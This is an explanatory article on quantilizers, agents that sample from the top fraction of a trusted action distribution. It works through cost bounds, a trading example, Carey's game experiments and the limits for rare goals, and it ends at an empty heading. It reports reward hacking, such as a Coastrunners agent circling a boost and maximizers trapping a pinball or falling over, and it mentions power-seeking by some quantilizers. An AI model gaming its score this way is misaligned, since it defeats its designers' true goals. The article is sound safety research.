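# Quantilizers and goals that require actions humans would almost never take

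## What a quantilizer does and what it guarantees

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent that chooses at random among the best-scoring actions in a trusted distribution, such as the top 10% of the things a person in its position might do. The design lies between an imitator, which copies the trusted distribution, and a maximizer, which takes whatever action scores highest. Jessica Taylor described it in a September 2015 forum post, the earliest in GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* index, and then in a workshop paper at the AAAI-16 conference, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. She was a research fellow at the time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment.

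Interest in quantilizers rests on a theorem that limits the harm they cause on average, including harm the designers forgot to count. The limit is a fixed multiple of the average harm from actions drawn at random from the trusted distribution. The multiple is 100 for an agent that keeps the top 1% of actions and a million for one that keeps the top millionth, so the guarantee weakens as the goal requires actions that people take more rarely.

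### The incomplete score

A maximizer needs a score, and designers seldom manage to put everything they care about into it. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Another agent, designed to lower cancer rates, could do so by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. Milder cases already exist. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners and maximized its points by circling a single boost without finishing the race.

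In each case the score is a decent guide among ordinary actions. For example, traders who make more money are generally better traders. But the highest scores go to actions that exploit whatever the score leaves out, and a maximizer chooses those actions. One response is to write better scores, and another is to design agents that do little damage with a bad one. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) treats the latter as a separate technical problem. Quantilizers take this second approach.

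Satisficing is an older, similar idea in which the agent accepts any action whose score passes some threshold. But the threshold doesn't restrict which of the passing actions the agent takes, and building a maximizer to pursue the goal is a very good way to pass it. Taylor's design adds a distribution that favors ordinary actions over strange ones.

### The selection rule

The definition has four ingredients.

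- The *base distribution*, written γ, gives each action a probability. It might reflect how likely a human is to take each action. An "action" can be a single move or a whole policy, that is, a plan for everything the agent will do in a task. The actions with a probability above zero form the *support* of γ, and an action with zero or negligible probability is *off-distribution*.
- The *proxy utility*, U, is the score the agent receives for each action, or its expected score where the outcome is uncertain.
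- The *hidden cost*, c, is the harm that U does not count. The agent does not know it, and often neither do the designers. It is never negative. One way to make it precise is to ask how much worse an action is than doing nothing, by the designers' true values, and to set the cost to zero where the action is no worse.
- The number *q*, above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of the base distribution that the agent keeps.

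The agent ranks the actions in the support from the highest U to the lowest. It goes down the list, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q, and discards everything further down. If the last action would carry the total past q, the agent keeps only as much of that action's probability as fits. It then divides the retained probabilities by q, which makes them sum to one, and draws an action from the result. Writing Q(a) for the probability that a q-quantilizer picks action a:

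- Q(a) = γ(a)/q for actions above the cut-off;
- Q(a) = whatever probability remains, for the action at the cut-off;
- Q(a) = 0 for actions below it.

When several actions tie at the cut-off, Carey orders them arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) splits the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. Nothing below depends on the difference.

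When q = 1, the agent samples from the whole distribution γ and is an imitator. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that picks the best action among those to which γ gives nonzero probability.

### A worked example

Suppose a trading agent has ten possible actions. The base distribution reflects what human traders do, the score is expected profit in thousands of dollars, and the hidden cost is harm to other people in the same unit. All the numbers are invented. The last column shows what a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses.

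| Action | Base probability | Score | Hidden cost | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a crash, then provoke one | 0.001 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Spread a false rumor about a company | 0.009 | 40 | 50 | 0.09 |
| Trade on original research | 0.04 | 20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Buy shares after a close reading of the accounts | 0.10 | 12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Follow the recent price trend | 0.15 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
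| Buy an index fund | 0.30 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy government bonds | 0.15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the money in cash | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on a friend's tip | 0.10 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Put everything into one random share | 0.05 | −10 | 4 | 0 |

The first three actions have a combined base probability of 0.05. Including all of the fourth would bring the total to 0.15, so the quantilizer keeps only half of the fourth action's probability, for a total of 0.1. Dividing each kept probability by 0.1 gives the last column.

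The imitator has an expected score of 4.91 and an expected hidden cost of 2. Half of that cost comes from the one trader in a thousand who crashes the market. The maximizer crashes the market every time, for a score of 100 and a hidden cost of 1,000. The quantilizer mostly does honest research but crashes the market one time in a hundred, for an expected score of 18.6 and an expected hidden cost of 14.5. Subtracting cost from score leaves 2.91 for the imitator, −900 for the maximizer and 4.1 for the quantilizer.

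An eleventh action, such as breaking into the exchange's computers, might score 1,000. If no human trader would ever do it, its base probability is zero, which makes it off-distribution. A maximizer that can choose any action would take it, but a quantilizer would not, at any value of q.

### The cost bound

The *cost bound* says that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof needs one fact, that the agent makes no action more than 1/q times likelier than γ does. For actions above the cut-off this ratio is exactly 1/q. At the cut-off it is 1/q or less, because the agent may keep only part of the action, and below the cut-off it is zero. Hence Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

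Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. Multiplying by c(a) preserves the inequality only if c(a) is never negative, so the theorem in this form assumes that no action has a hidden benefit.

In the trading example, the base distribution's expected cost is 2, so the bound for q = 0.1 is 20. The quantilizer's actual expected cost was 14.5. The proof doesn't depend on what c is or on whether U is a sensible score, so the bound holds even if the designer leaves out a dreadful side effect or gets the score badly wrong.

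If c equals 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, expected cost is the probability of catastrophe. The *base catastrophe rate*, ε, is the chance that one draw from the base distribution causes a catastrophe. A quantilizer then causes one with probability at most ε/q. With a base rate of one in a million and q = 0.01, that is one in ten thousand. A similar bound addresses the worry that a satisficer might hand its task to a newly built maximizer. If a human in the agent's position would do this only once in a million times, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand. The theorem covers a single choice, and the factor of 1/q can compound over a series of separate choices.

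For a maximizer, the corresponding ratio is 1/γ(a), where a is the action it chooses, and the designers have no way to limit this ratio. It is 1,000 in the example and infinite for the break-in.

### Why no other strategy does better

Taylor also proved that, for a given q, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score of any strategy that satisfies the bound for every non-negative cost function. The requirement covers every such function because nobody knows which one is real.

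Suppose a strategy P gives some action a\* a probability P(a\*) > γ(a\*)/q. Let the cost function equal 1/γ(a\*) on a\* and zero everywhere else. The base distribution's expected cost is then exactly 1, while the expected cost of P is P(a\*)/γ(a\*), which is more than 1/q and so breaks the bound. If γ(a\*) is zero, one can put any cost on a\* without changing the base distribution's expected cost, so the expected cost of P has no upper limit. Requiring the bound to hold for every cost function therefore amounts to capping the probability of each action a at γ(a)/q.

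The second step is to find the best strategy under those caps, which is the one a quantilizer uses. It gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next-highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

The theorem counts against a more obvious compromise, in which the agent maximizes a weighted sum of its score and some measure of how human-like the action is. Such an agent generally takes the same action every time. Carey points out that where actions form a continuum, each single action has a base probability of zero, so the agent's worst-case loss has no limit, however heavily the sum favors imitation. Randomizing helps because the agent no longer puts all its probability on one action that might do hidden harm.

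The standard is arguably too severe. The proof assumes an adversary who sees the agent's strategy and puts all the harm on the action the agent favors most, but real harm need not fall there. Designers who know something about where the harm lies can use that knowledge to do better than a quantilizer. Still, optimizing an incomplete score partly recreates the worst case, since the highest-scoring actions tend to rank there because of what the score omits, like the crash and the rumor in the table.

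### Choosing q

In a second post, from January 2016, Taylor reinterpreted the same mathematics, with U as an estimate of true value and hidden cost as the amount by which U overstates it. If the overstatement averages at most k across the base distribution, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. For a suitable q, no strategy can guarantee a higher expected true value. If this guarantee is still below zero, a cautious agent should do nothing.

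For the trading example, with k = 2, the trade-off looks like this:

| q | Expected score | Largest possible hidden cost (2/q) | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.91 | 2 | 2.91 |
| 0.3 | 12.20 | 6.67 | 5.53 |
| 0.1 | 18.60 | 20 | −1.40 |
| 0.01 | 46.00 | 200 | −154 |

The guarantee is best at q = 0.3, where the agent chooses from the top five actions in the table. The agent did well at q = 0.1, with a result of 4.1, but someone who did not know the hidden costs could not have relied on that result.

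In a forum post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey works out what this implies in general. If all actions score about the same, imitation is best, because leaving the base distribution adds risk without any gain. If k is zero, the agent can safely maximize within the support. For any k above zero, pushing q towards 0 helps only if the expected score keeps rising faster than 1/q, which he regards as pathological. Quantilizing beats imitation when some fairly common actions score much better than the average one. In the example, these are the research, the close reading and the trend-following, which together make up 29% of what traders do.

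### Drawing samples

When there are too many possible actions to rank, as with ten-page plans, sampling can approximate a quantilizer. The procedure is to draw n actions from the base distribution, score each, keep the best m, and pick one of those at random. The fraction m/n takes the place of q. A commenter in the forum discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing the actions from a language model that has been trained only to predict text, with no reinforcement learning, and adds from memory that the approximation has good guarantees.

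Among n draws, an action a appears nγ(a) times on average, and each appearance has at most a 1/m chance of being the final pick. The procedure therefore selects a with probability at most (n/m)·γ(a), which is the quantilizer's cap with q = m/n. This means the cost bound holds exactly, even for small samples, provided the draws come from γ. Small samples do lower the expected score. In the trading example, taking the best of ten draws gives an expected score of about 16.8 and a hidden cost of 14.4, compared with 18.6 and 14.5 for the exact rule. Drawing 1,000 and keeping 100 comes closer to the exact figures.

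Quantilizing can take a lot of computation, because a q-quantilizer needs at least 1/q draws and the agent must estimate a score for each one. A hundred draws for q = 0.01 may be feasible, but a million draws for q = 0.000001 may not be if each is a long plan whose effects the agent has to predict. A designer would then want the system to search for good actions directly, and must find another way to hold it to the cap. One suggestion is to train a second system that bets, at fixed odds, on whether an action came from the agent or from the base distribution. Another is to train the quantilizer against a system that looks for damaging cost functions, in which case the guarantee covers only the cost functions that system can learn.

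Carey built quantilizers from recordings of human play. He ranked the recordings by proxy score, kept the top fraction and trained neural networks to imitate them. He tested the quantilizers on three simulated tasks: a car that must climb a hill, a hopping robot, and a pinball game in which players can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxy got high proxy scores but poor true scores on all three tasks, and the quantilizers got better true scores than these agents. A 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task that met the theorem's conditions.

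The experiments were small, with five training runs per method. They also show that an agent learning from a fixed set of examples has fewer to learn from as q falls, a practical limit that the theorem does not cover. For example, the top 1% of the 3,835 hopping-robot recordings is about 38 recordings. Editors of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, describe the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

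### What the bound presupposes

The theorem limits a quantilizer's expected cost only relative to that of its base distribution, not in absolute terms, so the limit is high when the base distribution's expected cost is high. If traders crashed the market one time in fifty instead of one in a thousand, the imitator's expected cost would exceed 20 and the ceiling for the 0.1-quantilizer would exceed 200.

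Carey states the requirement as a condition on the demonstrators, whose own expected hidden loss must be at most k. They may leave a concern out of the score, but their behavior must then reflect it. A designer can forget to write "do not crash the market", so long as the traders the agent learns from almost never crash it. Without some such condition, no strategy could guarantee anything, since any action could carry the hidden loss.

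The protection therefore comes from the choice of γ, not from randomizing over top actions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* analyzes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, which gives every available outcome the same probability. If one set of outcomes contains a copy of a smaller set, then for most utility functions such a quantilizer is at least as likely to pick from the larger set, so it tends to favor positions that keep many outcomes within reach. The paper treats this as a form of power-seeking. The cost bound still holds for this agent, but a uniform draw from everything a powerful system could do may already have a very high expected cost. MIRI likewise cautions that Taylor's results depend strongly on how the designers specify γ. The usual proposal for γ is human behavior, or a model that predicts it, on the grounds that people doing ordinary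 things rarely cause disasters.

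## Why the guarantee runs out when success is rare

A quantilizer that draws on ordinary human behavior starts from actions that rarely cause disasters but also rarely cure diseases. A commenter in a 2023 forum discussion gave curing cancer and supervising the training of a superhuman AI as examples of goals outside the normal human range. For such goals, the designers want the agent to do something unlikely, so they cannot also restrict it to likely actions.

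We can make the conflict exact using the *base success rate*, p, which is the probability that one draw from the base distribution achieves the goal.

### The price of success

Take any strategy P that achieves the goal with probability s. An action's *probability ratio* is the number of times likelier the strategy makes it than the base distribution does. Let R be the largest such ratio, so that P(a) ≤ R·γ(a) for every action a. Adding up both sides over the actions that achieve the goal gives s on the left and R·p on the right. So s ≤ R·p, which means

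R ≥ s/p.

A strategy that succeeds with probability s must therefore make some action at least s/p times as likely as the base distribution does. If one draw in a million achieves the goal, succeeding half the time requires a ratio of at least 500,000, and near-certain success requires a ratio of about 1/p, or one million. The result also holds when outcomes are uncertain, with each action weighted in the sum by its chance of achieving the goal.

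The largest ratio matters because it is also the worst-case multiplier on hidden cost for any strategy, not only a quantilizer. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) confirms this in general form. Suppose the cost is 1 for every action that achieves the goal and 0 for all others. The expected cost is then p under the base distribution and s under the strategy, so it grows by a factor of s/p. Designers who assume nothing more about the cost cannot rule out this case, because whatever makes the actions succeed might also be what makes them harmful.

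A strategy that always achieves a rare goal is far from the base distribution even if the distance is measured with an average instead of the largest ratio. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) covers a family of measures of how far one distribution departs from another. The family includes the logarithm of the largest ratio and KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over the actions the agent takes. For every measure in the family, merging outcomes into coarser categories never increases the distance. Merging all actions into "achieves the goal" and "does not" puts a strategy that always succeeds at a distance of log(1/p) from the base distribution, where p is the base distribution's probability of achieving the goal. The distance between the unmerged distributions is therefore at least log(1/p).

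The calculation doesn't require P to be a quantilizer. In a 2023 forum question listed by GreaterWrong, Alex Altair asked why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution, for example by sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles. An agent that did this would obey the same inequality. If only the top millionth of actions achieved the goal, the agent would exclude all of them.

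If every success ranks above every failure, a quantilizer achieves a given success rate with the smallest possible maximum ratio between its probability of an action and the base distribution's. Setting q = p keeps all the successes and nothing else, so the agent always succeeds and the maximum ratio is exactly 1/p. Setting q = p/s gives a success rate of s and a maximum ratio of s/p. The ratio is large because success is rare under the base distribution, and a cleverer selection rule cannot reduce it without lowering the success rate.

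### Three goals

Suppose one draw in a billion from the base distribution causes a catastrophe, so the base catastrophe rate ε is 10⁻⁹. The table shows the resulting cost bound for three goals of different rarity. The numbers are invented.

| Base success rate, p | q needed for near-certain success | Bound on the catastrophe rate, ε/q |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1,000 |
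| 0 | none | no successful strategy has one |

For the one-in-a-million goal, the quantilizer causes a catastrophe at most one time in a thousand. That may be too high for some purposes, but it is a real limit. For the one-in-a-trillion goal, the theorem's upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is 1,000, which even an agent that always causes a catastrophe satisfies. The bound becomes useless as soon as q falls to ε.

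When p is zero, the quantilizer fails at every value of q. A strategy that succeeds must take an off-distribution action, like the break-in at the exchange, and Carey proves that nothing then limits its hidden cost. Even a base catastrophe rate of zero would not protect against this, since the demonstrators never tried the action.

When the base distribution is a model that predicts text, p may rarely be exactly zero, because such models usually give every sequence some probability. But p can still be small enough to put a goal out of reach. If success requires getting 1,000 yes-or-no choices right, and the base distribution gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, p is about 10⁻³⁰¹.

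### Settling for less success

A designer can lower the bound on catastrophe, ε/q, by raising q, but this lowers the maximum success rate in the same proportion. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of any successful action by at most 1/q, so its success rate is at most p/q. The ratio of this limit to the bound on catastrophe is p to ε for every q. For the one-in-a-trillion goal, raising q to 10⁻⁶ lowers the bound on catastrophe to one in a thousand, but the agent then succeeds at most one time in a million.

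The same two expressions give the highest success rate for a tolerated catastrophe rate, which can be written δ. Keeping ε/q at or below δ requires q to be at least ε/δ. Putting this value into p/q gives

highest success rate = pδ/ε, or 1 if that is smaller.

| Tolerated catastrophe rate, δ | Smallest allowed q | Success if p = 10⁻⁶ | Success if p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10⁻⁵ |
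| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |

If δ is smaller than ε, no value of q can guarantee a catastrophe rate of δ or less, because q cannot exceed 1 and even an imitator (q = 1) causes catastrophes at the rate ε.

When success is more common than catastrophe, no other strategy can have a stronger guarantee than this formula allows, because the harm might be spread evenly over the successful actions. Each successful action would then have an ε/p chance of causing a catastrophe. The base rate would still be ε, and any strategy that succeeds at rate s would cause catastrophes at a rate of at least sε/p.

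When success is rarer than catastrophe, every successful action could be catastrophic without raising the base rate of catastrophe above ε. A strategy that succeeds with probability s may then cause a catastrophe with probability s. In this case, a crude agent that maximizes with probability δ and otherwise does nothing can outperform the quantilizer. If doing nothing is harmless, this agent causes a catastrophe with probability at most δ, and it may succeed just as often. For the one-in-a-trillion goal and a δ of one in a thousand, its success rate is up to one in a thousand, compared with one in a million for the quantilizer. This does not contradict Taylor's optimality theorem, because the theorem covers hidden costs of any size, whereas the probability of a catastrophe cannot exceed 1. But the crude agent makes no use of the base distribution. It limits risk only by rarely acting, so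 it cannot succeed reliably without accepting an equally high risk of catastrophe.

*Mild optimization*, a wiki page on agents that do not pursue their goals to extremes, describes the same difficulty in terms of outcomes. It suggests that if good long-run outcomes are very unlikely under the status quo, a quantilizer's policies would tend to fall short of them.

Taylor and colleagues see the main problem with quantilizers as finding a distribution over actions in which a random action from the top 1% will probably solve the task, while a random action from the whole distribution is still safe. The first condition requires more than half of the top 1% to succeed, so p must be above 0.005, and the second requires ε to be very small. A designer who found such a distribution would have a large ratio of p to ε and would need a multiplier of at most 200.

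### What an empty bound leaves open

An empty bound does not mean that the agent is dangerous. When q = p and every success ranks on top, the quantilizer draws from the successful actions in proportion to their base probabilities. Its actual catastrophe rate is therefore the share of successful base actions that are catastrophic, which can be written h. The actions that are both successful and catastrophic have a combined base probability no larger than p and no larger than ε. Dividing by p gives

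0 ≤ h ≤ the smaller of 1 and ε/p.

h lies between 0 and one in a thousand for the one-in-a-million goal, but it could be anything from 0 to 1 for the one-in-a-trillion goal. If catastrophe is independent of success, h equals ε, and the quantilizer is as safe as an imitator no matter how rare success is.

Under the base distribution, there are 1,000 catastrophes for every success at the one-in-a-trillion goal. The catastrophes may all result from malicious or careless plans that have no bearing on the goal and never rank near the top, in which case h is 0. Or the only people who would ever reach the goal might be those who skip every precaution, and then h could be 1. Because p and ε are the same in both cases, the theorem gives the same bound for each.

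In the trading example from the first section, a bound of 1 or more, which rules out nothing, can apply to an agent that never does the harm or to one that always does. Let success mean a profit of at least $20,000, which has a base probability of 0.05, and let the harm be acting on a friend's tip, which may be illegal and has a base probability of 0.10. The bound for q = 0.05 is 2, yet the agent never acts on a tip, because tips lose money on average and rank near the bottom. Now let success mean a profit of at least $40,000, and let the harm be crashing the market or spreading a false rumor. Only those two actions earn that much, so success and harm both have a base probability of 0.01. The bound for q = 0.01 is 1, and the agent does harm every time.

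Knowing the actual risk of an ambitious goal requires knowing h for that goal, which depends on how people achieve such goals and what tends to go wrong when they do.

The calculation also assumed that the score ranks real successes first. An incomplete score may rank false successes, such as a treatment that only improves the test results, above real ones. Suppose real successes have a base rate of one in a million, and false successes are nine times as common and score higher. A quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶ then selects only false successes. Its best chance of real success is one in ten, at q = 10⁻⁵, where it selects from all the false and real successes.

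### When only costly actions are left

In a June 2017 forum post, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong explained how quantilizers fail. He pictured all the available actions as a cloud of points on a graph, with the proxy score on one axis and the amount by which that score overstates the action's true value on the other. Most actions have mediocre scores that overstate their value only a little. Fewer actions have better scores that are still only slightly overstated, and far fewer have the best scores, which are greatly overstated. A quantilizer does well if most of the actions it keeps have good scores that are only slightly overstated.

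A quantilizer picks mostly mediocre actions if q is too large, and only actions with high hidden costs remain if q is too small. At q = 0.01, the trading agent chooses only between the crash and the rumor, and its expected hidden cost is 145, ten times the figure for q = 0.1. In another of Armstrong's cases, every high-scoring action has a high hidden cost, so no value of q helps. He concluded that the designers in that case have mainly chosen a terrible score. He also considered an agent that picks at random among actions whose scores are within some percentage of the maximum. This agent is less likely than a quantilizer to pick mediocre actions but more likely to be left with only high-cost ones.

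These cases are consistent with the cost bound. The kept fraction can consist entirely of catastrophic actions only if those actions have a combined base probability of at least q. In that case ε is also at least q, which is exactly when the bound rules nothing out. If ε is one in a billion and q is one in a million, at most a thousandth of what the agent keeps can be catastrophic, but if q is one in a trillion, all of it can be.

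Sometimes the designers can fix the problem by raising q. This works in the trading example because harmless research ranks just below the rumor and also makes good money. But when a goal is so rare that q already equals p, everything below the cut-off is a failure, so raising q only adds failures.

Armstrong suggested choosing tasks for which a safe, high-scoring policy is known to exist. He imagined asking an agent to make one paperclip, with its score capped at one and the necessary metal and simple machinery nearby. He reasoned that if one safe policy exists, there are probably many similar ones. The designers have to judge for themselves that the safe policy exists, which is fairly easy for a paperclip because they can see how they would make one.

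### Selection in bits

A quantilizer that keeps a fraction q of its base distribution applies log₂(1/q) bits of selection. Keeping half the distribution applies one bit, keeping a quarter applies two, and each additional bit doubles the multiplier in the cost bound.

The unit comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he proposed to measure an agent by how small a fraction of the possible outcomes are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes the negative logarithm of that fraction. Achieving the second-best of eight outcomes is worth two bits, because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least as good. For a quantilizer, one weights actions by their base probabilities instead of counting outcomes equally.

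The rarity of success and of catastrophe can both be measured in bits. A one-in-a-million goal needs about 20 bits of selection, a one-in-a-trillion goal needs about 40, and a catastrophe with a base rate of one in a billion is about 30 bits rare. The upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is 2 raised to the goal's bits minus the catastrophe's bits. That is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, for the one-in-a-million goal, and 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, for the one-in-a-trillion goal. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound guarantees nothing once the goal needs at least as many bits as the catastrophe is rare.

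Measuring in bits also shows how quickly a goal can become that rare. If a plan has ten independent parts and one person in sixteen would get each part right, each part takes 4 bits and the whole plan takes 40.

### The bounded-output argument

In a November 2021 post listed on GreaterWrong, the forum user itaibn0 argued that a quantilizer is, for practical purposes, a perfect optimizer that can produce only a limited amount of output. The post claims that a quantilizer with n bits of selection scores about as well as an optimizer that must describe its strategy in n bits, though one may need a fixed number of extra bits to match the other.

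One half of the proof shows that the quantilizer matches the optimizer. It starts with the best strategy that fits into n bits and assumes that about one random strategy in 2ⁿ⁺ᶜ carries it out. A quantilizer that keeps the top 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ of strategies must then do at least as well as that best strategy.

To show that the optimizer matches the quantilizer, we can use a pseudorandom generator to produce a numbered list that is a fair sample of all strategies. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the first of these should appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ places. Its number takes about n bits to write, and specifying the generator and the instruction to follow that strategy takes a fixed number more. An optimizer with that much output could specify this strategy, so the one it chooses is at least as good.

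The post's author wrote that MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and had generally found this unsatisfactory. The author therefore considered quantilizers a failure.

A commenter pointed out that the equivalence depends heavily on the base distribution. A strategy with a short description has a high probability among random strategies, but not necessarily when the base distribution is human behavior. A program of a few hundred bits might do something that no person would ever do, so a bounded optimizer could choose it while a quantilizer could not.

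Another commenter described a version that works for human behavior, in which people steer a humanoid robot by joystick and make coffee about half the time. A quantilizer that keeps the top 25% of their attempts is equivalent to an imitator of those people that gets its random seed from a superintelligence limited to two bits of output. If random motor signals drove the same robot, it would almost always twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer based on those signals would need an extremely small q to make coffee.

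The claim is about scores, where a few extra bits may make little difference, but each extra bit doubles the harm that the cost bound permits. An overhead of 20 bits raises that limit by a factor of about a million.

The argument that quantilizers fail does not apply to common goals. Limiting how much a system outputs does not by itself limit the effects, since a short message can have large ones. A quantilizer also limits expected harm relative to the harm that the base distribution causes without any selection. Two bits of selection among human attempts at making coffee can at most quadruple the expected harm of those attempts, and they are enough to make the robot reliable.

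The argument against relying on the guarantee is much stronger for goals that people would rarely achieve. With forty bits, only five bytes of output, a superintelligence can choose among about a trillion complete human plans. Each is something a person might conceivably do, but together they may include nearly every harmful thing people ever do. The cost bound then permits expected harm up to about a trillion times that of a single human plan.

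## The case for using quantilizers only on modest tasks

One response to this limit is to accept it and give quantilizers only tasks at which people already succeed fairly often. Taylor proposed them for "limited optimization" in the title of her paper. MIRI's summary of the paper acknowledged that an agent that avoids extraordinary strategies loses some of the benefits of advanced AI along with some of the risks.

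Suppose one in fifty human attempts at a task is excellent, and the designers want an agent that is excellent every time. They can set q to 0.02, which limits the expected hidden harm to 50 times that of an ordinary attempt. If an ordinary attempt has a one in a hundred million chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's attempt has at most a one in two million chance.

With common tasks, designers can also estimate the risk from experience. By the statistical rule of three, if n independent trials pass without some event, its true rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. If people have done a task 300 million times without a catastrophe, designers can put ε below one in a hundred million. Nobody has a comparable record for curing cancer. But the rule covers only harm that somebody would have noticed, so it gives no assurance about damage that is slow or hard to trace.

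A commenter on the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly argues that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of system when the training distribution really is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering. In the commenter's view, they are not meant to make generative models, which learn to produce text or actions like those in their training data, safer. The commenter expects the trade-off between safety and filtering to matter little in practice, and worries more that the training distribution may be unsafe to begin with.

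The 2023 answer that contrasted curing cancer with ordinary tasks also describes when mild selection works. It was a reply to Alex Altair's question, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* The commenter accepted cutting off the upper end if most of the disasters lie among actions at about the 99.99th percentile and the task, such as stacking blocks, needs only a 99th-percentile action.

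In that case, an ordinary 0.01-quantilizer would still pick from the dangerous top 0.01% of actions one time in a hundred. Cutting off that top 0.01% would remove the danger, and the quantilizer would still stack the blocks. The same cutoff would not work for curing cancer, because the useful actions are at least as rare as the ones the designers would like to cut off.

### Carey's four conditions

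In his February 2019 forum post comparing quantilization with imitation, Carey gave four conditions that a task must meet for quantilization to be worthwhile:

- It is enough to do better than a human demonstrator by some small factor, 1/q.
- Everything important is either in the score or in the demonstrators' behavior.
- The agent does not reduce how often very large, unseen benefits occur.
- The score rises steeply enough among the better actions to make it worth departing from imitation.

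The first condition excludes unprecedented goals, which need a very large factor. The third is needed because the cost bound assumes that no action has a hidden benefit. Some ordinary human actions may do immense good through long chains of consequences, and an agent that selects actions for a high score might take them less often while still causing much of the harm that human actions cause.

On tasks that meet the first and fourth conditions, good performance is uncommon but not rare. Carey hoped that some realistic and even pivotal tasks would meet all four conditions, but he thought the question was open and needed experiments.

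### Tests on three games

In Carey's experiments from the same year, quantilizers got better true scores than maximizers on three tasks of this modest kind. People could do all three, and each had a proxy score that a maximizer could exploit.

| Task | Human recordings | Proxy score | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and did not go to the finish | Somewhat worse |
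| Hopping robot | 3,835 | Forward lean at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01 |
| Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

Carey recorded the car games himself. He and a student volunteer recorded the hopping robot over about four hours, and the pinball games came from an existing collection. Forward lean was a reasonable score among human players, since those who leaned more also tended to do better, and it failed only when an agent pushed it to the extreme.

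His results chart shows quantilizers with q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although the methods description gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperformed the baselines, which included imitation. But the quantilizers clearly beat imitation only on the hopping robot at q = 0.01. Larger values of q made little difference there.

For the car and the robot, the proxy score rose as q fell, as expected. Pinball showed no clear trend, so selecting the better recordings did not reliably raise even the proxy score. One likely reason is a shortage of data, since the top 1% of 380 recordings is about four games. Carey also noted that a trained network only approximates the quantilizer that the theorem applies to.

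The networks for the car and the robot had just two layers of 20 units, so the results are a weak guide to what a modern system would do. The quantilizers did avoid the failures that ruined the maximizers, but the results give much less reason to think that a quantilizer will outperform a plain imitator, even on a task suited to quantilizers.

### When the good action is rare

Curing cancer and supervising a more capable system both lie outside this modest range, but for different reasons. In scientific discovery, the main obstacle is a tiny base success rate, though the result may still be easy to check. For example, a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, however hard it was to find. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions many examples of feedback from small, specialized verifiers improving a strong language model in some respect.

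A reliable check solves the problem of false successes that outrank real ones. The agent can draw plans from the base distribution until one passes, which takes 1/p draws on average. The result is a random draw from the successful plans, the same as a quantilizer with q = p would choose. Easy checking therefore makes the quantilizer simpler to build, but the cost bound is still ε/p.

But how plans are tested affects how much harm the search can do. If the only way to test a plan is to carry it out, each of the 1/p attempts has a probability ε of catastrophe, so the expected number of catastrophes is ε/p. If one plan in a trillion achieves the goal and one in a billion is catastrophic, that is 1,000. If the designers can test plans on paper or in a computer, they carry out only the plan that passes, and the only remaining risk is that this plan is catastrophic.

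A test for success can also miss harm. A trial might show that a drug shrinks tumors but not detect damage that appears decades later. A general limit on side effects is difficult to add for a goal this large. Taylor and colleagues describe an agent that must build a house while changing the world as little as possible. It might build the house and then keep the owner from moving in, because living there would affect the owner's career and the local economy. They expect this problem to be worse for large-scale goals such as curing cancer, where the intended effects are enormous.

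Discovery tasks therefore vary in how far they are from the modest range. A proof that people can check before using it is less dangerous than a treatment they can test only on patients. Finding either may still require more draws than anyone can make.

### When ordinary responses may be unsafe

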